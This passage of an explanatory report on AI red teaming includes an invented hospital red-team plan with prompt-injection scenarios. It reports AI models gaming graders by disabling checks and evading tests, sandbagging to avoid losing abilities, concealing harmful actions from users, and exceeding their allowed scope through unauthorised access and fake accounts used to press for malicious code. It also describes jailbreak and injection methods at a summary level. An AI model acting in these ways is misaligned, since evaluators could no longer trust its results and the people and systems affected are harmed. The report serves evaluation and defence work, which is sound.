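Microsoft's team also found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which are expensive and usually require full access to the model. This helps the hospital, which lacks both the money and the access. Each type of input still needs its own test. For example, one of Microsoft's models usually refused illegal requests typed as text but was much easier to manipulate through images.

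### Open exploration and fixed policies

Ofcom distinguishes between open-ended exercises, where testers look for anything that seems wrong, and targeted ones, where they test whether the system breaks a particular rule.

Open exploration can find problems that nobody has thought to prohibit. When outside testers tried the voice features of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. OpenAI then built protections and an automatic test for this behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues admit that, after open exploration, the company has the difficult task of deciding whether each finding breaks an existing policy, calls for a new one or is acceptable.

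Targeted testing avoids most of these arguments. Snap gave its hackers about a hundred descriptions of images that its rules prohibited, so everyone knew what counted as a flaw. The results are also easier to count. Ofcom recommends reporting the share of prompts that produce the harm being tested (the attack success rate) and setting a limit above which the model counts as unsafe.

The success rate of prompts means little for open exploration. Suppose one tester finds a flaw on the tenth prompt and stops, giving a success rate of 10%. Another finds the same flaw on the tenth prompt and then tries 90 successful variations, giving a rate of 91%. The system is equally safe in both cases. An exploratory exercise should report the flaws themselves and how long each took to find.

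The label "safe" can also cover different results. The testing company ActiveFence separates a refusal from an answer that shows the model didn't understand the request. If a model doesn't understand a dangerous request, a better version may understand it and comply.

J-AISI's procedure is mainly targeted, since each attack comes from a risk scenario, but J-AISI also encourages testers to follow up anything unexpected. Most organisations should do both targeted and exploratory testing. They can choose the policy tests in advance and reserve a set amount of time for exploration, so that neither crowds out the other.

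### Manual, automated and AI-run attacks

J-AISI describes three ways to carry out attacks. They suit different parts of the work.

| Method | What it covers well | What it costs | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tool with prepared attacks | Thousands of known attacks, in the same form each time | Little per attack; some set-up | Misses attacks specific to the system; reports many successes that aren't real |
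| Human testers | New attacks, and long attempts that respond to the system's answers | The most time and money | Results depend on the tester's skill; tired reviewers miss things |
| AI agent that writes its own attacks | Many variations towards a set goal, including some that experts might not think of | Computing time and skilled supervision | May pursue the wrong goal if the instructions are poor |

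Large-scale human testing is slow. Ofcom reports that Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 paid testers. Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024 and found fully manual testing impractical, so it built a free tool, PyRIT, to help. The team still regards human judgement as crucial.

Combining the methods is often cheaper. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave GPT-4 its human testers' prompts as examples and had it generate many more. This produced an automatic test that the company could rerun on later versions.

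False positives are the main problem with automated tools. Suppose a tool tries 10,000 attacks and 50 succeed. If its grader catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures, it will report 244 successes, of which only 45 are real. J-AISI therefore treats automated results as candidates for experts to confirm by hand. Checking 244 answers is manageable, and without that check the reported number of successes would be about five times the true number.

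The grader would also miss five real successes. If the hospital read 100 of the 9,756 unflagged answers, it would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. Adding known harmful answers, as in its earlier grader check, would work better.

Ofcom found both false positives and false negatives. One developer's classifiers mistook belly buttons for sexual content, and a popular tool for detecting hate speech misidentified 87% of the real hate speech in a test.

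J-AISI's advice from March 2025, still the latest edition as of August 2026, presents AI agents as a supplement to human experts. That is probably out of date, because models can now complete much longer tasks. An organisation that can afford an AI attacker should give it a larger share of the work. The attacker needs the same isolation as any other agent under test.

Small organisations may find even the automated tools difficult. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) acknowledges that turning the institute's guides into tests takes specialist knowledge and trial and error. To help, the institute released a free evaluation tool with test data in September 2025.

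### Where the guides disagree

Ofcom recommends ten practices:

1. Define the harm clearly.
2. Choose measures and safety limits.
3. Build a diverse team.
4. Repeat the exercise after every major change.
5. Match the resources to the risk.
6. Document the results and share them as widely as possible.
7. Be ready to act on them.
8. Keep open the option of cancelling the launch.
9. Use other methods of evaluation too.
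10. Keep up with new research.

Most of these fit into J-AISI's procedure, but the sixth conflicts with it. J-AISI wants the report strictly protected because attackers could use it. Ahmad and colleagues also worry that publishing a new way round a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model. Ofcom wants openness so that users and customers can judge the risks. An organisation can largely address both concerns by publishing what it tested, what kinds of flaw it found and whether it fixed them, while keeping the working attacks private.

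The eighth practice fills a gap in J-AISI's procedure, which goes from the findings to an improvement plan without a step for deciding whether the organisation should abandon the product.

Ofcom's first practice is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming differs from running a safety benchmark partly because testers explore harms that nobody has defined yet. For example, their team has studied how scammers might use a model's ability to persuade people. Ofcom's advice therefore suits targeted tests better than exploratory ones.

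The guides also differ on whose behaviour red teamers should imitate. J-AISI defines red teaming from the attacker's viewpoint, although it mentions users who come across harmful information by accident. Microsoft's team imitates ordinary users as well as attackers, and Ofcom includes ordinary use among its scenarios. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that OWASP also recommends considering the person affected. This broader approach is clearly better for the hospital, where a hurried nurse is more likely to cause harm than a hacker.

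OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) organises the work by what testers examine: the model, how the organisation has built it into a product, the infrastructure, and the system's behaviour in use. This structure suits security teams that already divide their work this way. J-AISI's steps are easier to follow for a first exercise because they show who does what and when.

### The hospital's red-team plan

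All the details of this plan are invented. The hospital has chosen three risk scenarios, one of which involves no attacker.

| | Personnel folder | Planted document | Hurried nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | A curious clerk, from a personal or shared login | A member of staff who can upload documents | A nurse with no bad intentions |
| Possible harm | The clerk reads a colleague's disciplinary record | False advice about insulin reaches the wards | A patient gets a dose from a superseded policy |
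| Kind of attack | Direct prompt injection, or simply asking | Indirect prompt injection | None |
| Feasibility + impact | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Attempts | Five clerks, one afternoon each | Five questions, ten times each | 40 questions in the nurses' own words, five times each |
| The attack succeeds if | Any detail from an invented record appears, even once | Any of the 50 answers repeats the false advice | The pharmacist finds any answer with a dose that the current policy doesn't give |

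In the last row, "success" means that the testers found a fault. The hospital should also record near misses, such as when the search tool fetches the planted document but the model ignores it. In that case, the first defence has failed and only the second has worked.

The hospital has 12 of its 25 working days of staff time left after the capability assessment. The IT engineer needs three days, and the assistant's manager and a pharmacist need two each. The five clerks need two and a half days between them, and two nurses need one day between them. The data-protection officer needs one day and the risk manager half a day. Nobody on the staff has attacked an AI system before, so the hospital also has to pay an outside specialist for six days. The engineer couldn't take that role in any case, because the engineer wrote the access rule.

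Executives approve the plan, the specialist signs a contract and the supplier gives permission before the two weeks begin.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The specialist, manager and engineer study the system and settle the scope |
| 2 | The engineer builds the test copy and fills the personnel folder with invented records; the manager circulates the contact list |
| 3 | A workshop agrees the risk scenarios and their scores, and the specialist plans the attacks |
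| 4 | The specialist runs an automated tool against the model and checks its reported successes by hand |
| 5 | The specialist and pharmacist write the procedures |
| 6 | The clerks try to get into the personnel folder |
| 7 | The specialist tests the planted document |
| 8 | The nurses' questions go through the assistant, and the pharmacist marks the answers |
| 9 | The specialist explores freely and repeats any attack that worked |
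| 10 | The engineer closes the exercise down |

On day 6, each clerk tries two copies of the assistant, one of which has a deliberately broken access rule. The clerks don't know which is which. If none of them gets into the broken copy, their failure to get into the other one is little evidence that it is safe.

The whole exercise stops if an attack reaches the live assistant, if real information about a patient or employee appears, or if the supplier asks for a halt. The manager can restart it only after the engineer has explained what happened. Any tester can also stop at any time without giving a reason.

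The exercise continues after a successful attack. If a clerk gets into the sound copy of the personnel folder, the clerk phones the manager at once, and the launch is postponed until somebody fixes the fault. The other clerks carry on because the records are invented and there may be another way in.

On the last day, the engineer deletes the test accounts and the planted document, restores any settings the team changed, and searches the live assistant to make sure none of the false insulin advice reached it.

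## What does red teaming find, and what does it miss?

After its two weeks, the hospital will have a list of flaws, which may be empty. How useful that list is depends on how well red teaming works in general. Published results from several large exercises are fairly consistent. Determined testers almost always find something, but the number of flaws they find is poor evidence of how many remain.

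### An early experiment with 324 testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the Anthropic exercise mentioned earlier. Each tester talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. After every message, the tester saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Testers didn't know which of 12 models they were attacking. The models came in three sizes, each with four levels of protection. The testers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful.

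| Version | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The model saw one example conversation | The baseline |
| Prompted | The model saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | No harder to attack than the plain version |
| Filtered | The model wrote 16 replies, and the tester saw the two that a scoring model rated least harmful | Hardest to attack, often because its replies were evasive |
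| Trained on human feedback | Training rewarded replies that the scoring model preferred | Harder to attack as the model grew, on one of two measures |

The result for the prompted version is the best argument for red teaming here. Anthropic had already tested that kind of prompting with a fixed set of questions and found that it worked well, but people who could adapt their questions found that it had almost no benefit.

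The result for the version trained on human feedback is less reliable because it comes from the scoring model, which also supplied the rewards in training and so was bound to give that version high scores. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size.

Those ratings were also unreliable. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the testers and reviewers together was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the only options were success and failure. Agreement among the reviewers alone reached 0.55. When people disagree this much about whether an attack succeeded, a small difference between two models' success rates means very little.

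### Two public competitions against agents

Later exercises gave testers more specific goals. Gray Swan, a security company, has run two large competitions with government institutes and AI developers, in which members of the public attacked AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the earlier competition, and Gray Swan (2025) lists each model's results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the later one.

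| | Published in 2025 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Where the attack went | Typed into the chat or hidden in data | Hidden in data only |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated rule | Usually, the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user concealed this |
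| Lowest success rate | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

In one of the 2025 scenarios, which could have come from the hospital, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to make it reveal another patient's. Over the month, participants successfully attacked every model in that competition many times. Larger models weren't reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded slightly more often (2.58% against 2.41%).

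NIST notes that participants in the later competition again found at least one successful attack on every model. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, but Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants showed no sign of running out of attacks when the competition ended, so the total number of successful attacks depends partly on when the competition closed.

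These rates don't predict how often real attacks will work. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker seldom has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound, but only for attacks limited to a single turn. An attacker who can respond to the agent's behaviour might do better. Developers have also since replaced most of the models tested.

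### How long the safeguards hold

Testers can also measure a model's resistance by how long experts take to break its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute records the time its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers had found one in every system they tested. For biological misuse, however, the time they needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, says it rose from about ten minutes to seven hours.

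That improvement is narrow. Davies reports that the team took about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get other harmful content from it. Davies attributes the progress to developers' investment in safeguards, because models' benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

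FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives July results for four models. Testers attacked them under identical conditions, trying to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

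Hours and dollars are easier to use than a percentage because an organisation can compare them with the time and money a likely attacker would spend. They are still rough measures, since a figure for one model may come from a single search by one team, and a lucky guess could have shortened it. They also measure the effort needed to find a method, and a method that took experts seven hours to find may take someone else minutes to copy.

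### Why two success rates often can't be compared

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but testers can count both in several ways. Suppose a team makes ten attempts at each of 20 harmful goals, and its grader marks 12 of the 200 attempts as successful.

| What the team counts | Successes | Out of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 12 | 200 attempts | 6% |
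| Only attempts that testers submitted for grading | 12 | 48 attempts | 25% |
| Goals reached at least once | 6 | 20 goals | 30% |
| Every attempt, without five goals that were harmless after all | 4 | 150 attempts | 2.7% |
| Every attempt, if the answer must be good enough to use | 3 | 200 attempts | 1.5% |

The team could honestly report any of these as its success rate, and the highest is 20 times the lowest.

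The competitions' success rates also depend on which attempts are counted. The 8,648 successes in the later competition are 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. The totals for the 2025 competition imply a rate of about 3.4%, yet the paper also gives an overall average of 12.7%, perhaps because that average counts only submitted attempts. The rates also depend on how success is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the attack success rate against it was 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also met the other conditions, such as concealment. The fall in the lowest rate from 1.47% to 0.5% therefore doesn't show that the best model became three times as safe.

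Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mistakes to a medical study that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. In one published test of 17 jailbreak methods, each method had about 50 tries per request, while requests without a jailbreak had one. When Chouldechova's team gave these plain requests 50 tries too, on the model Llama 2 7B, 83% succeeded at least once, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the published test. The two tests didn't use identical graders, but most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage probably came from the extra tries.

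The goals of an attack may be badly chosen. The same published test included ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The test still counts an answer to an acceptable request as a successful attack.

The measured success rate of attacks can depend heavily on the grader. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues applied eight automatic graders to the same 1,040 replies from two of Meta's models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A person who marked all the replies found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, but two of the automatic graders ranked the models in opposite orders.

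| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marker | 4.2% | 5.0% | Used as the reference |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Missed many fake news stories and reviews from Llama 3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | Flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons |

Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it as violent, and two others treated it as a parody. The models are old and the graders were compared with only one human marker, so the exact error rates may not apply elsewhere. But a company that used only one of these graders could have announced that its newer model was safer or more dangerous when the human marker saw hardly any difference.

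Two rates are comparable if the testers used the same goals, the same number of attempts and the same definition of success, and checked the grader on each system separately. Rates from a single competition come fairly close to meeting these conditions. In the later competition, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, who didn't know which model was which. The large gap between the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore probably real, although participants chose where to spend their effort.

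### Different testers find different flaws

The best test of red teaming would be to give several equally skilled teams the same system and compare the flaws they find. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's 2022 exercise. Anthropic's own staff informally attacked the models and found a class of successful attacks, based on role-play, that was missing from the exercise's dataset of 38,961 attacks. The paid testers also never tried to obtain malicious code, though the models had been trained on a lot of code. About 50 testers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some just filled in a template, since Anthropic paid most of them by the task.

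Individual skill matters even in a large red-teaming competition. Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template that worked, with tiny changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant contributed every version of it. Without that person, the other 463 participants might have missed the most widely effective attack in the competition.

An organisation that can afford two teams can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. For red teaming, the estimate is usually too low, because flaws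 that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other too.

Comparisons between human and automated attacks are less informative than they look. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack in the human competition counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while an automated attack counted if the agent completed the attacker's task alone. Part of the competition's prize money also went to whoever found the shortest successful prompt, which is a different aim from finding as many flaws as possible.

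Any such comparison will date quickly. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models have beaten the AI Security Institute's most difficult practice network. Breaking into a network isn't the same skill as getting round a model's safeguards, but automated red teaming has probably improved too.

### Is it security theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and 104 research papers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they argue that when people present red teaming as the answer to every risk, it comes close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

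Their case starts from the premise that the aims of red teaming are vague. Most of the exercises looked for harmful behaviour in general, and some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. This premise is weaker than it was in 2024, because both of Gray Swan's competitions had specific goals and written criteria for success. But it still holds in part, since 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

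Outsiders also learned little about what the testers had done. Developers published examples of the harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises, and nobody published the full cost of any exercise. Customers who don't know what the testers left out can't tell whether the testing covered their own use.

The developers also had no obligation to fix what the testers found. All six exercises revealed problems, but none led to a decision against release, and the developers often gave few details of their fixes. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while an external team usually has no power to block one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, observe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way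 to report one. Fixes therefore seem more feasible than the critics implied, but developers still don't have to make them.

If these premises hold, a company that announces it has red-teamed its product will reassure people whatever the testers found. People will be most reassured if the testers found nothing, even if they checked for only a few kinds of harm.

The argument is good, but its conclusion is narrower than the phrase "security theatre" suggests. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do effective work in private. They also found that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence counts against relying on red teaming alone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming (2025)* similarly calls red teaming a small part of the tools organisations need, and criticises current practice for concentrating on technical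 flaws in models.

Defenders reply that red teaming is for discovery, and that measurement comes afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise success rates but accept that red teaming can supply an "existence proof". A single example shows that a system can fail in a certain way, however many attempts it took to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues defend red teaming because it imitates real attacks on complete products, which model benchmarks don't do. They also think some scepticism about current efforts is healthy.

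Successful attacks found through red teaming can be reused to measure how well models resist them. After Gray Swan's later competition, the organisers selected 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% and Qwen3 VL 235B on 53%. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. A team that wants a demanding test for its own system should therefore collect attacks that have worked on the most resistant models. It should also run each attack several times, because attacks often failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had first worked on.

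This defence is convincing when an exercise finds problems. It doesn't help a company that advertises that it found none, because that doesn't prove there are none to find.

### What a clean report shows

A red-teaming report that finds no problems is evidence that particular people, with a certain amount of time, skill and access, failed to reach particular goals on one version of a system. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example because it states the limit, an estimated $14,000, so readers can see that it doesn't cover an attacker with $100,000. It also doesn't cover the newer models that both developers have since released.

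The AI Security Institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they had tested by the end of 2025. If other testers report no flaws in a frontier model's safeguards, they may well have been less skilled or had less time. Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a defence have easily beaten some defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

Even an excellent red team would miss some harms. If the hospital's assistant gives slightly worse answers to staff who write less fluent English, testers can find this only by comparing many answers. Testers may also fail to recognise a harmful answer. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their testers knew enough about weapons to judge instructions for making a bomb.

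Suppose four of the hospital's five clerks get into the copy with the broken access rule, and none gets into the copy with the real rule. That is fair evidence that the real rule has no fault as obvious as the planted one, but not evidence about false advice in a planted document, an outsider with a week to spare, or the model the supplier will install next spring. If the report lists only "no unauthorised access" as the result, an executive could easily assume that it covers all of these.

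## What if the model recognises or exploits the test?

A test result is useful only if the model did the task the testers had in mind, tried to do it well, and behaved as it would have outside the test. Any of these assumptions can fail.

A model may use a shortcut to score well on a test. Suppose the IT department in our invented hospital saves the 200 test questions and their agreed answers in a folder that the search tool can read. The assistant could then copy the answers, and a perfect score would not show how well it handles new questions. Shortcuts are mainly a problem for capability evaluations, because they inflate scores.

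A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion *evaluation awareness*. It mainly makes propensity evaluations less reliable, because they are meant to measure what a model does in ordinary use.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. It is most serious in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score may lead a developer to release a model with weak safeguards. A model can suspect it is being tested and still do its best, so evidence that it is aware of the test isn't evidence of sandbagging.

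### How often agents take shortcuts

In late 2025, NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, searched the transcripts of its own agent tests for "evaluation cheating". A model cheats in this sense if it exploits a gap between the ability a task should measure and how the testers set the task up, so that success no longer measures that ability. The term doesn't imply bad intentions. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* explains that violating the evaluator's intent is what matters for the measurement, whatever the model itself intended.

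CAISI distinguishes *solution contamination*, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

| Benchmark | What the agent should do | What some agents did instead | Kind | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a hacking puzzle | Looked up published solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
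| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a software fault | Looked up a later version of the code, where somebody had already repaired it | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a software fault | Switched off the check that revealed the fault | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through one particular flaw | Overwhelmed the server with data | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

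These rates are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases. They are also averages over several models, which can hide a larger effect on one of them. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench tasks and found that five successes came from grader gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. That is 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's, enough to change the order of two models with similar scores. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

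Failed attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI ran on Cybench tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and none guessed right.

In July 2026, UK AISI tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried to get round the rules, GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1%. This rate isn't comparable with CAISI's figures, which count only cheating that produced a successful solution. CyberScoop reports that the models failed to acknowledge what they were doing, and that when a user challenged them, they called it wrong less than half the time. Asking a model whether it cheated is therefore a poor check.

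It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI found no link and suspects that cheating depends on training methods instead. But when researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of well-known benchmarks, more capable models generally cheated more often. The two results may be compatible. Cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task, so skill at finding loopholes matters more on these benchmarks. Even if more capable models are no more inclined to cheat, their attempts may succeed more often.

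### How often models suspect a test

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of its findings, as described in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. Considering the possibility is different from believing it, and neither shows that the model acted differently as a result.

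Anthropic's November assessment of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure. cheema (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

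The 43% is therefore more worrying than the 96%, but it still doesn't show whether awareness of the test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or no estimate of either. The criticism is fair because a customer needs to know how the model will behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

Other developers' models also recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

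A model that suspects a test may behave better, as people usually assume, but it could also behave worse if it concludes that nothing it does is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents don't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, but they show why believing it was a test is a poor excuse, since that belief can be wrong.

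Another incident shows how hard it is to separate the effect of test awareness from the effect of training. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and UK AISI investigated, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

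### Why unspoken awareness is harder to measure

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can search the text for remarks about being tested. These remarks are easy to count, but the count can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, with no large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

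A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, as Anthropic acknowledged when it released Mythos 5. Models' written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do that much maths without writing it down can probably also judge that a scenario looks artificial.

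To measure unspoken awareness, researchers look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test. They found this pattern in roughly 29% of Mythos Preview's main behavioural tests, although the written reasoning didn't mention a test. This method requires access to the model's internals, and its accuracy depends on whether the pattern represents awareness of a test rather than, say, fiction in general.

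The most useful experiments change a model's awareness of being tested and then observe its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the activity linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview, the model's alignment results got somewhat worse. Some of its good behaviour therefore probably depended on recognising the test, although suppressing part of a model's activity can also damage it in other ways. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* (2025) describes a similar problem with training models not to scheme, that is, not to secretly pursue goals their developer didn't intend. The training greatly reduced scheming, but part of the improvement came from evaluation awareness. OpenAI made the opposite change by telling its agents that a monitor was watching, and they wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning.

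Testers without access to a model's internals can instead make the test more realistic. UK AISI built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test. But a model that doesn't mention testing may still be able to recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four models and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of the models differed in how often they brought up testing unprompted, but both could tell test scenarios from real ones.

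### Does sandbagging happen?

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal or sandbagging. Sometimes the score itself helps tell these apart. A model that gets only 10 of 100 four-option questions right, below the 25 expected from guessing, almost certainly can identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them.

Models can sandbag without being told to, at least when they have a reason. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read in a document that a high arithmetic score would lead its developer to remove some of its abilities. It then did worse on the test, though nobody had told it to. The scenario was artificial and the model is old, so the experiment doesn't show how common sandbagging is in current models.

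Further training seems to be the best way to recover a hidden ability. In an exercise that UK AISI published in 2025, one team trained some of the models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Training on even a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well.

A jump in the score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, but this hardly matters for decisions about safeguards. If a model scores 40 before training and 70 afterwards (invented figures), the developer should plan for a model that can score 70, whatever the reason for the 40. The exercise tested only models that researchers had taught to sandbag, so training may not work as well on a model that learned to do so by itself.

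### What testers can do

| Measure | Helps most with | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Read some transcripts and scan the rest | Shortcuts and voiced suspicion | Anyone who has full transcripts |
| Close loopholes and state the rules | Shortcuts | Anyone who runs the test |
| Make the test resemble real use | Suspicion | Anyone; deployers have the best material |
| Compare with behaviour in use | Suspicion | Deployers for their own system; developers more widely |
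| Read or suppress internal activity | Unspoken suspicion | For a closed model, only its developer and outsiders with special access |
| Train the model further | Sandbagging | Mostly the same, though some developers sell limited retraining |

Spot checks can easily miss behaviour that occurs in one run out of 300. CAISI's automatic scanner, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), uses three reviewer models. Each receives the transcript, a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, the original score and the intended solution. The reviewers report any cheating they find, with a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a case if their average confidence is at least 5.

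CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a scanner that flags too much, having people review what it flags, and using their decisions to improve the rules. Cases where reviewer models disagree are especially useful because they often reveal an unclear rule. As with any grader, people should also read some of what the scanner did not flag.

CAISI later contributed these lessons to a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* summarises the method, from preparing the logs to designing a scanner and testing it in repeated rounds. The paper includes examples using Inspect Scout, a free tool that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs, so a small organisation doesn't have to write its own scanner.

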